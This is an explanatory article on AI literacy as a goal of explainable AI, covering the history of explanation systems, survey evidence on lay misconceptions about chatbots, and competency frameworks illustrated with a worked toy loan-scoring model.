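# AI literacy as a goal of explainable AI: what lay people need to understand about how AI works and what it cannot do

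## What are AI literacy and explainable AI, and how did the two come together?

AI literacy is the knowledge and skills a person needs to evaluate AI systems critically, communicate and work with them, and use them as tools. Explainable AI (XAI) is a branch of computer science that develops methods for showing people why an AI system produced a result or how it behaves in general. Education researchers did much of the work on AI literacy, while engineers started XAI and psychologists and interface designers joined later. Researchers in both fields now consider lay people, who have no technical training in AI but may use it, be subject to its decisions, or vote on how governments should regulate it.

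Most of these systems are built with machine learning, which derives the rules for a decision from data instead of having a programmer write them. For example, a bank that wants to predict which applicants will repay a loan collects records of past borrowers, including whether each one repaid. A training procedure then adjusts the numbers in a formula, called the model, until the formula's outputs fit those records as well as possible, and the bank applies the model to new applicants. A very simple model might add two points for every 10,000 of yearly income, subtract three for every 10,000 of debt, and add one for each year in the current job. These point values come from training, but a person at the bank chooses the cutoff for lending, such as five points or more. Real models can contain billions of such numbers, and nobody can tell the reason for a decision just by reading them.

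A large language model, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, is a machine learning system for text. It is trained to predict the next word or word fragment in passages from an enormous collection of web pages, books and computer code. Developers then train it further on sample answers and ratings of its own answers, so that it responds usefully to requests. When someone types a question, the model computes a probability for every possible next fragment. The software selects one, appends it to the text and repeats the calculation. Many products include a search tool, but the basic procedure does not check sentences against the facts, so a fluent answer can be false.

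### Kinds of explanation

Suppose an applicant to the toy bank earns 40,000, owes 20,000 and has been in her job for one year. Her score is 8 − 6 + 1 = 3, and the bank refuses the loan. XAI researchers would distinguish several explanations she might receive.

| Kind | What it gives | The refused loan |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Local | Reasons for one output | "You scored 3 and needed 5, and your debts cost you 6 points." |
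| Global | An account of how the system behaves in general | "The model rewards income and time in a job, and penalises debt more heavily than it rewards income." |
| Feature-importance | The inputs that counted most | "Compared with our average applicant, your debts lowered your score by 3 points and your short time in the job by 2." |
| Counterfactual | What would have had to differ for the output to change | "With an income of 50,000 you would have received the loan." |
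| Example-based | Comparable cases | "An applicant who earned 41,000, owed 21,000 and had one year in the job also fell short." |

These categories overlap. "Local" and "global" describe how much an explanation covers, while the other labels describe its form, so a feature-importance chart can concern one refusal or the average over every applicant. (The average applicant in the table earns 40,000, owes 10,000 and has three years in the job, which makes 8 points.)

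All five sentences are accurate, but the applicant could read them and still know very little about AI. She would not learn from them that the weights came from the records of earlier borrowers, that a person picked the cut-off, or that the score might be unreliable for someone unlike those borrowers. A fuller global explanation could include such facts, but otherwise she would need to know them already.

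### What AI literacy covers

The usual definition of AI literacy comes from *What is AI Literacy?* (Long and Magerko, 2020), which describes it as a set of competencies that let people "critically evaluate AI technologies", "communicate and collaborate effectively with AI", and use it "as a tool online, at home, and in the workplace". Long and Magerko reached this definition through a scoping study, a deliberately loose kind of literature review, of 150 documents. These included university syllabuses, opinion polls and ten papers on explainable AI. The competencies they list range from recognising that a product uses AI to questioning the data behind it.

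Long and Magerko also relate AI literacy to other kinds of literacy. They treat digital literacy, the competencies needed to use computers, as a prerequisite. Data literacy, the ability to read, analyse and argue with data, overlaps with AI literacy because machine learning depends on data. Scientific literacy, an appreciation of the aims and limits of science and some of its main ideas, helps people make sense of machine learning, but Long and Magerko do not consider it a requirement. They do not require programming either, because they regard it as a barrier for many learners and unnecessary for most people who encounter AI in daily life.

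Other researchers have since defined AI literacy differently. Kalff and Simbeck (2025), in *Explained, yet misunderstood*, include attitudes as well as knowledge and skills. *The AI Literacy Heptagon* (2025), a paper on university teaching, states that higher education still lacks a unified definition. But the 2020 wording is still in use, and *Thinking Like a Scientist* (2025), a study of interactive simulations as teaching tools, adopts it almost unchanged.

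### Explanations before machine learning

Some programs could explain their conclusions decades before the term XAI was in use. In the 1970s, researchers at Stanford University built MYCIN, which advised physicians on bacterial infections and the choice of antibiotics. MYCIN was an expert system, meaning that it worked from if-then rules that its builders had obtained from medical specialists. Under one rule, if an organism was gram-negative and round, there was strongly suggestive evidence (0.8 on the program's scale of certainty) that it was *Neisseria*.

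*Methods for Generating Explanations* (Scott, Clancey and colleagues, 1977) described how MYCIN produced its explanations. MYCIN's developers composed its rules from 60 building blocks, each with an English template, so the program could print any rule as a readable sentence. It also recorded each goal it had pursued and each rule it had tried. If the program asked whether a patient had caught an infection in hospital, the physician could type WHY to see the current goal (finding the category of the organism), the conditions already established, and the rule that required the missing fact. Typing WHY again moved one step up the chain, to the goal of identifying the organism. Typing HOW moved back down, to the rules or the physician's earlier answers behind an established condition. Today these would be called local explanations, and they were unusually faithful because MYCIN displayed the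 same rules it was using.

William Clancey then used MYCIN's rules to teach medical students through a tutoring program called GUIDON. MYCIN's explanations seemed suitable because its designers had meant them to educate naive users. In *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, Clancey (1983) reported his surprise at how little they could help a student. One rule forbade tetracycline for children under eight but did not include the reason, which is that the drug settles in developing bones and blackens the permanent teeth. A student could therefore memorise the rule without understanding it. Other features of MYCIN's behaviour had no medical rationale. The program tried competing rules in the order people had entered them, which partly determined which question it asked first, and a student could have mistaken that sequence for a diagnostic strategy.

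GUIDON's troubles show that a faithful record of a program's steps can be a poor lesson, though they are not direct evidence about teaching people how AI works, because GUIDON taught medicine. Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues (2019), in *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, found the same problem across the expert systems of the period. They trace the phrase "recap as explanation myth" to Johanna Moore and William Swartout. It refers to the mistaken belief that summarising a program's inner workings is enough to explain it. Yet users wanted explanations. In a ranking reported by Moore and Swartout, users placed explaining decisions to physicians first among 15 desirable abilities of a medical system, and never making an incorrect diagnosis fourteenth.

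Developers responded with programs, several of them tutoring programs, that tracked what a user already knew and could take follow-up questions. Then expert systems fell out of favour, and from the early 1990s to the early 2010s research on explanation went through what Mueller and colleagues call an "Explainability Winter". According to *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021), van Lent and colleagues first used the abbreviation XAI during this lull, in 2004.

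### DARPA's programme

Machine learning revived the subject because its most successful models were also among the hardest to understand. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, drew up an XAI programme in 2015 and ran it from 2017 to 2021 (Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, 2021, *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program*). Its call for proposals, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (DARPA, 2016), asked for explainable models and explanation techniques that "enable end users to understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" AI systems. Because the trust must be appropriate, explanations fail to meet this aim if they always increase a user's trust, even when they explain the system's mistakes.

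Gunning and Aha (2019), in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, describe three technical strategies:

- "Deep explanation" modifies a neural network so that it learns features people can recognise, or so that it generates explanations along with its outputs.
- "Interpretable models" have a more readable structure from the start, such as a list of rules.
- "Model induction" leaves the original model alone and treats it as a black box. The researcher varies the inputs, observes how the outputs change, and infers a simpler model that behaves approximately the same way.

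The toy bank needs none of this, but a bank with an opaque model could use model induction to approximate how its scores respond to debt. The applicant would then receive an explanation of that approximation, which may behave differently from the real model.

DARPA's end users were not the general public. Gunning and Aha give two examples, both of people who depend on a particular system in their work: an intelligence analyst who receives recommendations from a data-analysis system, and an operator who sends an autonomous vehicle on a mission. DARPA hoped these users would learn more than the reason for one decision, since its definition of explainable AI also covers a system's strengths and weaknesses and its likely future behaviour. The evaluation plan therefore included not only whether users found an explanation clear, but also their task performance, their trust, and the quality of their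 mental model, the internal picture of a system that a person uses to predict what it will do. A user with a good mental model could say where the system was likely to fail.

That comes close to AI literacy, but it covers only a single system. An analyst might learn exactly when one image classifier makes mistakes without learning how classifiers are built. In their review for the DARPA programme, Mueller and colleagues suspected that the newer methods often failed to provide even this narrower understanding. They suggested that most users may want help understanding a system for the future, while most explanations justify what it is doing now.

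### Explanation as a way of teaching

Long and Magerko proposed using explanation for a different purpose, to teach people about AI. Alongside their competencies, they listed "design considerations" for developers and educators. In the first, Explainability, they suggest that people who design lessons about AI consider visualisations, simulations, interactive demonstrations and explanations of how an AI system reaches its decisions. They noted that many explainable systems were for experts but that researchers had begun to try them with novices, for instance by letting learners test hypotheses in a simulation or correct a program after seeing its reasons. Citing earlier studies, they also warned that exposing too many components of a system can overwhelm people, while exposing too few can hold back learning. They based their advice on a reading of the literature, not on an experiment of their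 own.

Three years later, on 28 April 2023, the two authors helped to bring the research communities together by holding a workshop with Jessica Roberts and several other colleagues at CHI, the leading conference on human-computer interaction. The proposal, *AI Literacy* (2023) by Long, Roberts and colleagues, planned four panels, on schools, designing learning experiences, ethics and public policy, and explainable AI. Upol Ehsan, an XAI researcher who had led earlier workshops on human-centred explanation, was to chair the panel on explainable AI, which would explore "how XAI can contribute to broadening public understanding of AI". With this panel, the idea that explanation interfaces might educate the public, and not only the users of a particular tool, became an explicit topic for discussion.

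It is less certain how much of that discussion took place. The online timetable for the CHI 2023 workshop lists sessions for the other three panels and a session called "Situating AI Literacy", but none with explainable AI in its title. The organisers may have moved the topic into another session. The CHI 2023 conference programme also listed a separate workshop on human-centred explainable AI.

In *Using Learning Theories to Evolve Human-Centered XAI*, written for the same conference, Cortiñas-Lorenzo and Doherty (2023) found that the XAI literature rarely mentioned learning goals and focused more on trustworthiness and regulatory compliance. They proposed treating explanations as learning material, which would mean setting learning objectives in advance and borrowing assessment methods from education. They accepted that if learning is the goal, explaining the algorithm may be unnecessary,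 because a plain statement of the model's limitations, or a chance to test the system with different inputs, might serve people better. They also cited psychological research in which people learned more from producing an explanation themselves than from receiving one.

### Have the two fields merged?

Kalff and Simbeck, who test explanations on personnel managers with different levels of AI literacy, wrote in September 2025 that the discourses on AI literacy and explainable AI had "evolved independently (with few exceptions)". One exception appeared a month later. In *What Do People Want to Know About Artificial Intelligence (AI)?*, Molaei, Robert and Banovic (2025) showed 83 people videos of driving scenes, supposedly recorded from an autonomous vehicle, and gave some of them explanations in text, answers to their questions, or both. They then assessed participants' understanding of the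 vehicle's decisions and their general AI literacy. Researchers would need to measure general AI literacy to find out whether explanations educate people about AI.

Papers in each field now cite work from the other. *AI Literacy Assessment Revisited* (2025), a paper on testing literacy through occupational tasks, cites an experiment on how explainable AI affects trust. *Explanations as Dialogues* (2026), on conversational XAI, cites the CHI workshop. But what researchers measure has changed less. In its summary of human-centred XAI research, *Explanation Navigator* (2026) lists users' understanding of AI systems, their trust in them and whether they think them fair, and mentions related work on whether people interpret explanations correctly. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) tested whether text from a language model improves visual explanations, and its two main hypotheses concerned how well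 people felt they understood the AI and how much they said they trusted it. On the education side, *Google, AI Literacy, and the Learning Sciences* (2026) describes a growing body of research on school lessons, equity, students' confidence and teacher training. These are only a handful of papers, but they suggest that Kalff and Simbeck's description still mostly holds.

### Two claims about explanation and literacy

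Where the two fields overlap, there are two competing claims. The first is that explanations build AI literacy. On this view, people who repeatedly see why a system reached its results will come to understand how such systems work and where they fail, and an explanation interface can reach adults who will never take a course. Long and Magerko's advice to educators suggests this view, as did the plan for the CHI panel.

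The other claim is that explanations work only for people who already have AI literacy. Kalff and Simbeck, who put this most directly, say people must already have "the cognitive and critical frameworks" to make sense of an explanation. They argue that readers need to know something about how developers train and evaluate a model to understand a list of feature weights, and that readers can't understand an explanation of one candidate's ranking unless they know that the same feature can count differently in another case. This is plausible because the best-known explanation tools, as Molaei and colleagues observe, were built for engineers who needed to debug their models. *Comparables XAI* (2026) notes that many common techniques require numeracy, practice in reading graphs and familiarity with formal logic, which is partly why it develops example-based explanations.

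The claims that explanations build AI literacy and that they require it cannot both be true in their strict forms, since a person with no AI literacy could not acquire it from explanations that only the literate can use. Weaker versions are compatible, because a little prior knowledge might be enough to get started, or a well-designed explanation might supply the background it depends on. To test whether explanations build literacy, researchers need to question people about a system other than the one they saw explained, and score the answers instead of asking people how much they think they learned. To test whether explanations require literacy, researchers need to measure it before anyone sees an explanation and then compare how much people at different levels gain.

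## What do lay people get wrong about AI?

Both claims depend on what people believe before they see an explanation. Someone who thinks a chatbot copies its answers from a database needs different help from someone who has never wondered where the answers come from. Most surveys on this question come from the United States, so the percentages may differ elsewhere.

### Failing to notice AI

Some people do not realise that a product uses AI. In December 2022, about two weeks after the release of ChatGPT, the Pew Research Center asked 11,004 US adults six multiple-choice questions about AI in everyday technology. In one, the right answer was a fitness tracker, and the other options were a thermometer, a home COVID-19 test, a pulse oximeter and "not sure". *Public Awareness of Artificial Intelligence in Everyday Activities* (Kennedy, Tyson and Saks, 2023) reports that 68% recognised AI in the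 fitness tracker, 65% in customer service chatbots, 64% in product recommendations, 62% in cameras that recognise faces, 57% in music playlists and 51% in spam filters. Only 30% got all six right, with 53% of people with a postgraduate degree doing so, against 14% of those who had not gone beyond high school.

Gallup (2025) ran the newest comparable survey, of 3,975 US adults in late 2024, but used a different method. Only 36% said they had used an AI-enabled product in the past week, although 99% had used at least one of six common products that contain AI. Gallup concludes that almost two-thirds of Americans use AI without knowing it. That may be too strong, since some of them may know that a shopping site uses machine learning but not think of it as an AI product. Many people may now take "AI" to mean ChatGPT. When Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026) asked 5,119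 adults in February 2026 for the first type of AI that came to mind, 29% named chatbots and 8% named robots or science fiction.

In the 2026 survey, 36% of respondents thought they interacted with AI several times a day or more, up from 27% in December 2022. But 10% were not sure whether they ever read the AI summaries at the top of search results.

### Folk theories

People who know that an algorithm is at work usually have some idea of how it works, even if nobody has taught them. Researchers call these ideas folk theories. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) defines them as intuitive, informal explanations, often partial and unspoken, that people use to make sense of a technology and decide how to act towards it. Lin adds that experts have them too, and that a researcher can hold both a folk theory and a technical account of the same system.

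In 2015 Motahhare Eslami and colleagues showed 40 Facebook users which of their friends' posts the site had left out of their News Feed. More than half (62.5%) had not known that an algorithm was selecting posts. Participants often thought that friends whose posts they never saw had chosen to exclude them.

A folk theory can be crude and still be good enough, as long as it doesn't lead people to expect the wrong thing. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) cites earlier research in which undergraduates pictured the internet as a "huge information resource", with no sense of the infrastructure underneath. Someone with that picture can still find a train timetable.

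### The Eliza effect and the Tale-Spin effect

One common mistake is the Eliza effect, the tendency to credit simple machinery with a mind. It is named after ELIZA, a program Joseph Weizenbaum wrote at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the mid-1960s, whose best-known script imitated a psychotherapist. The program looked for keywords in each sentence and fitted the remaining words into a template. If someone typed "It seems that you hate me", ELIZA found "you" and "me", took the word between them and produced "What makes you think I hate you?" It had no information about what hatred is. People confided in it anyway, and Weizenbaum later wrote that his secretary, who had watched him build the program, asked him to leave the room while she used it.

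People also make the opposite mistake of taking a complicated program for a simple one. Noah Wardrip-Fruin named this the Tale-Spin effect in his book *Expressive Processing* (2009), after James Meehan's 1970s program that wrote animal fables. Tale-Spin gave each character goals, beliefs and relationships, and worked out what the character would plan to do. But readers saw only flat sentences about a hungry bear looking for honey, which made the program look much simpler than it was.

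In both cases people judge how a program works by what appears on the screen. This might also be why spam filters were the hardest example in Pew's 2022 survey, since users see only that some messages have moved to another folder. An explanation interface would have to show ELIZA's users how little the program was doing, but show Tale-Spin's readers that it was doing more than they could see.

### What students bring to a first course

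In *Can You Teach Me To Machine Learn?*, Sulmont, Patitsas and Cooperstock (2019) interviewed ten instructors about what students with no background in computer science or statistics misunderstand about machine learning. The instructors taught the subject to such students in fields including biology, psychology and journalism. They often mentioned that students attributed human qualities to computers, expecting a computer to have common sense or intuition, or to take in an image or a sentence much as a person does. One instructor who also taught computer science students saw this problem only among the students without that background.

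The students also thought machine learning needed few human decisions. A biology professor's students were surprised that a person decides when to stop tuning a model. Someone who thought this about the toy bank would assume the computer had set its lending cutoff.

This evidence is second-hand because Sulmont and colleagues interviewed instructors rather than students. The interviews were also short, at 21 minutes on average. The instructors reported that beginners mostly had no idea how machine learning works, rather than a wrong idea. The preconceptions students did have were that machine learning was powerful, that it would get them a job, and that it was too hard for people like them.

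It can be hard to tell from a survey whether someone has a wrong idea of how AI works or no idea at all. A person who has never thought about how a chatbot works can still tick the answer that sounds most likely, and if that answer is wrong, the results will show a misconception.

### Where people think a chatbot's answers come from

In August 2025 the Searchlight Institute and Tavern Research polled 2,301 US adults about AI and published the data. *How do people think AI works?* (2026), a blog post, reanalyses the answers. Most people (86%) knew that chatbots write text and answer questions. Far fewer knew what a chatbot is doing when it responds:

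| Answer | Share choosing it |
| --- | --- |
| Looking up the exact answer in a database | 45% |
| Guessing which words should come next, from patterns it has learned (correct) | 28% |
| Following a script of prewritten responses | 21% |
| Passing on an answer that a human in the background writes | 6% |

These shares add up to 100%, so there is no separate share for people who did not know. Random guessing would give each answer 25%, so fewer than 28% may have actually known the correct one. People chose the database answer much more often than chance would predict, and the hidden human much less often.

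The poll also asked how AI systems learn to write, and 39% correctly answered that they read huge amounts of text. Another 33% thought that programmers had written down rules for writing, and 23% that people had typed in answers to millions of questions. The last answer is partly right, since developers do use some human-written answers in the later stages of training. The instructors reported that their students underestimated people's role in machine learning, whereas a third of the public credited programmers with a role they do not have. Both groups overlooked the work people do, such as choosing the data and deciding what counts as a good answer.

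The wording of a question can considerably affect how much people seem to know about AI. *U.S. Adults Fail AI 101* summarises an Allen Institute for AI quiz of 1,547 US adults, in which only 16% reached the pass mark of 12 out of 20. Yet substantial majorities knew that AI learns from large quantities of data, a statement that is easier to accept in a true-or-false quiz than to pick out from plausible alternatives.

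The database question is also ambiguous because many chatbots now search the web. Someone who has seen a chatbot list its sources has reason to say that it looks things up, even though the model still composes the answer by prediction. *PatchLens* (2026), a project that adapts research on the inner workings of models for non-experts, avoids this ambiguity in its knowledge test. One question is about a chatbot that "cannot search the web or use other lookup tools", and one wrong answer is that the model retrieved a stored value from an internal database of facts. Another is about why a model produced a false statement. The correct answer is that it predicted likely text, as it does when it produces true statements.

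Even the correct answer in the Searchlight poll can mislead people who treat it as a complete explanation. Lin counts "just autocomplete" among the six misconceptions. The software around the model may run a search or a calculation and feed the result back in, so the whole product can do things the phrase doesn't suggest.

Using chatbots does not seem to teach people how they work. In the Searchlight data, 27% of regular users chose the correct answer and 44% chose the database, almost the same as in the full sample. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports a similar result from July 2026. Researchers asked 5,154 US adults to judge whether 12 statements about AI were accurate. The average score was 48%. Daily users scored 49%, though they were much more confident that they understood the basics. The Rutgers team recruited people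 from an online panel rather than by random sampling, but a one-point gap is tiny in any case.

### Do people think chatbots tell the truth?

In the Searchlight poll, 51% of people knew that an AI system "hallucinating" means it is making things up. Another 21% took the word literally and thought the AI was creating images in its mind, and 18% thought too many questions had overwhelmed it. The question tested whether people knew the term, and someone could know that chatbots get things wrong without knowing what "hallucinate" means. The result therefore doesn't support the blog post's conclusion that half the public does not know that AI can make things up.

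*U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) used plainer statements in an October 2025 survey of 2,519 US adults, and the results look much better.

| Statement | Agree | Neither | Disagree |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Generative AI systems "can distinguish what is true and false" | 26% | 26% | 48% |
| "With a well-written prompt, AI will always tell you the truth" | 18% | 31% | 51% |
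| "AI only makes things up when someone uses it in a bad way" | 15% | 36% | 49% |
| "If AI is connected to the internet, it will never make things up" | 9% | 24% | 68% |
| "AI may give you a wrong answer when you ask it a fact" | 66% | 25% | 9% |
| "Even when an AI gives a definitive answer, it might still be wrong" | 74% | 20% | 5% |

Hardly anyone believes that a chatbot is always right when it sounds certain. People often agree with survey statements whatever they contain, which may make the results in the last two rows look better than they are. But about half or more also rejected each of the false statements about prompts, misuse and the internet. The first statement is harder to mark as right or wrong, because prediction alone does not check a claim, but a chatbot with a search tool sometimes can.

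People seem to be mistaken more often about when AI makes errors. Nearly one person in five thought that a good enough prompt guarantees a true answer, and 15% thought that AI only makes things up when someone misuses it. People with these beliefs might blame themselves for a false answer, or trust the next one because they phrased the question carefully.

Experience may explain why people know more about AI's errors than about how it works. In the same survey, 53% said AI had given them a wrong answer that sounded real. A user can notice a false answer, but nothing on the screen shows whether it came from a database or from prediction.

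### Memory and feelings

Whether a chatbot learns from a conversation depends on the kind of memory, and Lin distinguishes three. The model's weights, the numbers set during training, stay fixed while people chat. The context is the text that the software gives the model, including the conversation so far, and it has a maximum length. The product may also store notes or logs separately, and the company may use those logs to train a later model.

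People can overestimate or underestimate how much a chatbot retains. Someone who corrects a chatbot's mistake may see it use the correction for the rest of the conversation and conclude that it has learned, although the correction will not carry over to other people's conversations. Someone else may assume that nothing is stored and type in medical details that the company then keeps. Lin cites a user study in which people misunderstood what the different kinds of memory store and reuse, but gives no figures for how many hold either belief.

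*Close encounters of the AI kind* (Rainie, 2025) reports a January 2025 survey of 500 US users of language models. About half (49%) thought the models were smarter than themselves, and 11% said that a model had seemed to express sadness. People can say this without believing that the model is sad, just as they can say it of an actor or a song. Philosophers and scientists also still disagree about whether an AI system could have experiences, so there is no agreed answer against which to judge users' beliefs.

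The mental capacities people attribute to AI also depend on how someone introduces the technology. In the experiment described in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025), one group saw the models presented as companions, while another received an explanation of how the models work and answered questions to check their understanding. The companion framing changed the mental capacities that participants thought the models had. Survey answers about a chatbot's mind may therefore partly reflect how chatbots were recently presented to the respondent, for example in an advertisement.

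### Which errors change behaviour?

There is evidence of an effect on behaviour for only a few of these errors. One is failing to notice an algorithm. When Eslami and colleagues contacted the participants in their Facebook study again two to six months later, they found that learning about the algorithm had led people to use the site more actively.

Beliefs about a chatbot's mind also appear to matter. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* describes 2025 research by Rapp, Di Lodovico and Di Caro on how people react to nonsensical answers. People with a computer science background or long experience of language models treated such an answer as an error and carried on. Novices thought the model had produced it of its own accord, which they found uncanny, and some of their unease spread to AI in general. The two groups probably differed in other ways too, so this belief may not fully explain the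 novices' reaction. Lin cites other user studies in which human-like features of an interface changed how people judged accuracy and risk, though a change in judgement may not change what people do.

*How do people think AI works?* argues that people who imagine a chatbot retrieving verified facts from a database will trust it too much. This is plausible, but the poll did not test it, which weakens the case for correcting that belief. Other surveys show that people do rely on chatbots unwisely. In Rainie's survey, 23% of users said they had made a significant mistake or a bad decision by relying on a model. Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026) found that 28% of adults had asked a chatbot about a symptom or a medication in the past week, and that one in four had acted on the answer without checking it elsewhere. Neither result links this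 behaviour to the belief that chatbots retrieve answers from a database. Only 16% in the Washington survey trusted AI "a lot" to be accurate, so some people may act on an answer because it is quick and free, whatever they think produced it.

The instructors whom Sulmont and colleagues interviewed thought students have more trouble learning if they believe that computers think like people or that machine learning needs few human decisions. This is a practical problem only for people taking a course. The beliefs that chatbots follow a script or that programmers write their rules are, for now, just factual errors, but they could affect how people vote. Someone who thinks programmers wrote every rule might expect a regulator to find the unfair one and order the company to delete it.

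## Which parts of an AI system should a lay person understand?

Anyone who wants to correct these beliefs has to decide what to teach, because few lay people have time for a course on all of AI. Researchers and governments have published lists, usually called competency frameworks, of what an AI-literate person should know and be able to do. All of them include some knowledge of how AI works, but they differ over how much. Some written since the release of ChatGPT are mostly about using the tools well.

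### Seventeen competencies

Long and Magerko drew 17 competencies from the 150 documents in their review. They listed the main ideas in each document, grouped similar ones, and kept the ideas that fit their definition of AI literacy, had support from numerous sources and looked useful to designers and educators. They sorted the competencies under five questions.

| Question | Competencies |
| --- | --- |
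| What is AI? | (1) Recognise which technologies use AI; (2) discuss what makes a person, an animal or a machine intelligent; (3) know that there are many ways to build "intelligent" machines; (4) distinguish narrow AI from general AI, which would rival people across many fields |
| What can AI do? | (5) Identify the problems that AI handles well and badly; (6) imagine future uses and their effects |
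| How does AI work? | (7) Know what a knowledge representation is; (8) describe how computers reason and make decisions; (9) know the steps of machine learning; (10) recognise the human role in AI; (11) have basic data literacy; (12) recognise that computers often learn from data, including one's own; (13) interpret data critically; (14) know that some AI systems act on the physical world; (15) know what sensors do |
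| How should AI be used? | (16) Describe different views on the main ethical issues |
| How do people perceive AI? | (17) Understand that people can program AI systems |

Nine of the 17 competencies concern how AI works. To identify these, Long and Magerko reviewed university syllabuses in machine learning, AI, cognitive science and robotics, which is why sensors and robots have separate entries. The topics ranged from general ideas such as planning to specific techniques such as Markov models. Most of the courses were for computer science students, so they kept the general ideas and left out the individual algorithms.

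One of the two questions behind Long and Magerko's review was what AI experts think non-technical learners should know, so their list of competencies mainly reflects what specialists consider important. They did not test whether people who have these competencies judge AI systems better, and they presented the framework as the start of a conversation.

Some competencies are also so broad that it is hard to tell when someone has met them. For example, describing how computers make decisions could take one sentence or a whole school term. Following one system from beginning to end makes it easier to see what the competencies involve.

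### Who makes the decisions behind a loan model?

The ninth competency covers the steps of machine learning: gathering and preparing data, selecting a model, training it, testing it and using it to make predictions. The tenth covers the role people play. At the toy bank, the two are hard to separate because people make decisions at nearly every step.

Suppose the bank wants a new model that estimates each applicant's chance of repaying as a number between 0 and 1. Managers must first decide what the model should count as repaying. It could mean returning all the money by the end of the loan, or never falling three months behind. A man who missed three payments after an operation and later caught up would have repaid under the first definition but not the second.

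An analyst then gathers the records, say 10,000 loans from the past ten years. The records include only people who got loans, because the bank never found out whether the people it refused would have repaid. If its loan officers used to turn away most self-employed applicants, the records will contain few self-employed borrowers, and those few probably had unusually strong applications. The model's estimates for other self-employed people will be less reliable.

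Each record needs a label, "repaid" or "not repaid". The bank's payment system can supply most of the labels, but someone has to decide what to do with a loan that the bank renegotiated, or one that a borrower's brother paid off. For other kinds of AI, labelling can be a large job. To build a system that finds tumours in scans, developers usually need thousands of scans on which radiologists have marked the tumours.

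Developers choose which facts about an applicant the model will use and what kind of formula it will be. Training then sets the numbers in the formula, and developers decide when to stop training. They test the model on loans they kept out of the training data, and a manager decides whether it makes few enough mistakes. Managers also set the threshold, the lowest estimate at which the bank will lend. Loan officers review refusals when applicants complain.

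People who know these steps are less likely to think that machine learning needs few human decisions, or that programmers write the rules. No programmer at the bank wrote a rule that 10,000 of debt should lower an applicant's score by three points. The statement "humans play a role in AI" is accurate but of little use on its own, because people need to know which decisions humans made.

### One applicant, from form to refusal

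The applicant who earns 40,000, owes 20,000 and has been in her job for one year now applies to the bank again.

Her application form turns her circumstances into three numbers. These numbers are a knowledge representation, the subject of the seventh competency. Long and Magerko define a knowledge representation as a model of the world in a form that a computer can handle, and add that it always loses some knowledge. The applicant has worked in the same hospital laundry for three years, but a contractor took it over last year and became her employer. The form has a box for "years with current employer", so she enters 1.

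The eighth competency is about how the computer gets from those numbers to a decision. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that training has produced the same points as before:

1. The model adds 8 points for her income, subtracts 6 for her debt and adds 1 for her time in the job, which makes 3.
2. It multiplies the 3 by 0.18 and subtracts 0.05, which gives 0.49. Training also produced these two numbers.
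3. It puts 0.49 into a standard formula, the logistic function, which converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The result is 1 / (1 + e^−0.49), or about 0.62.
4. The bank's software compares 0.62 with the threshold of 0.70 and refuses the loan.

If the model's estimates are accurate, about 62 out of every 100 applicants with this score would repay. By refusing all 100, the bank avoids about 38 bad loans and turns away about 62 people who would have repaid. The model rates this applicant as more likely to repay than not, so the refusal is not a prediction that she will default.

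Whether the bank should lend to her depends on how much it would gain or lose, which the model's estimate does not include. Suppose the bank earns 3,000 on a loan that is repaid and loses 7,000 on one that is not. At a 0.70 probability of repayment, it breaks even, because its expected gain (0.70 × 3,000) and expected loss (0.30 × 7,000) are both 2,100. At the applicant's 0.62, it would expect to lose 800 on each loan. If borrowers had to put up a car as security, and this cut the loss on a default to 4,500, the bank would break even at 0.60, and the applicant would get her loan with the same score.

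She asks for a review, and a loan officer finds that she has done the same job for three years. He changes the 1 to a 3, which raises her total to 5 points and her estimate to 0.70, just enough for the loan. The officer corrected an input, without overruling the model or finding a fault in its formula. An applicant who thought the computer's decision was based on her whole situation would have less reason to ask which facts it used.

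The twelfth and thirteenth competencies, on learning from data and interpreting data critically, would have prompted her to ask how similar the bank's past borrowers were to her. The 0.18, the 0.05 and the points all come from those borrowers' loans, so the less the borrowers resembled her, the less reliable these figures are for her. If hardly any of them worked for contractors that had taken over existing staff, the bank has little evidence that "years with current employer" means the same thing for her as it did for them.

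### Technology, people and steps

The steps from input to output are also central to the model that Pinski and Benlian (2023) proposed in *AI Literacy – Towards Measuring Human Competency in Artificial Intelligence*. Pinski later reprinted the paper in his doctoral dissertation, *Artificial Intelligence Literacy* (Pinski, 2024). Pinski and Benlian, who study information systems, wanted a questionnaire that would suit people in different jobs, such as the developers of an AI tool and the sales staff who use it. They reviewed earlier research, interviewed five experts and arrived at five dimensions of AI literacy.

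| Dimension | What it covers | At the bank |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI technology knowledge | What AI is built on, how it differs from other software, where people use it | The loan model gets its weights from past loans, while the program that calculates interest follows a fixed rule |
| Human actors in AI knowledge | Who is involved besides programmers, and what people do better or worse than AI | A loan officer can find out why an applicant's employer changed |
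| AI steps knowledge | What input AI needs, how it processes it, and how to interpret and use the output | Three numbers go in, and 0.62 is an estimate |
| AI usage experience | Having used different types of AI, and using them often | An officer has worked with hundreds of scores |
| AI design experience | Having designed AI models or helped to develop AI products | An analyst has trained the model |

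The first three dimensions are explicit knowledge, which people can read about or learn from a teacher. The last two are tacit knowledge, which they gain by doing something.

Pinski and Benlian originally treated input, processing and output as separate dimensions, but merged them after a trial with 50 people because the answers overlapped too much for the statistical analysis to separate their effects properly. However, they had selected participants who could program and used technology very often, and who may well have known a similar amount about all three. A lay person's knowledge could be much less even. The loan applicant knows what she wrote on the form and could learn to read 0.62 as an estimate, while knowing nothing about how the model arrived at it. Merging the three steps makes sense for a short questionnaire, but a teacher still has good reason to treat them separately.

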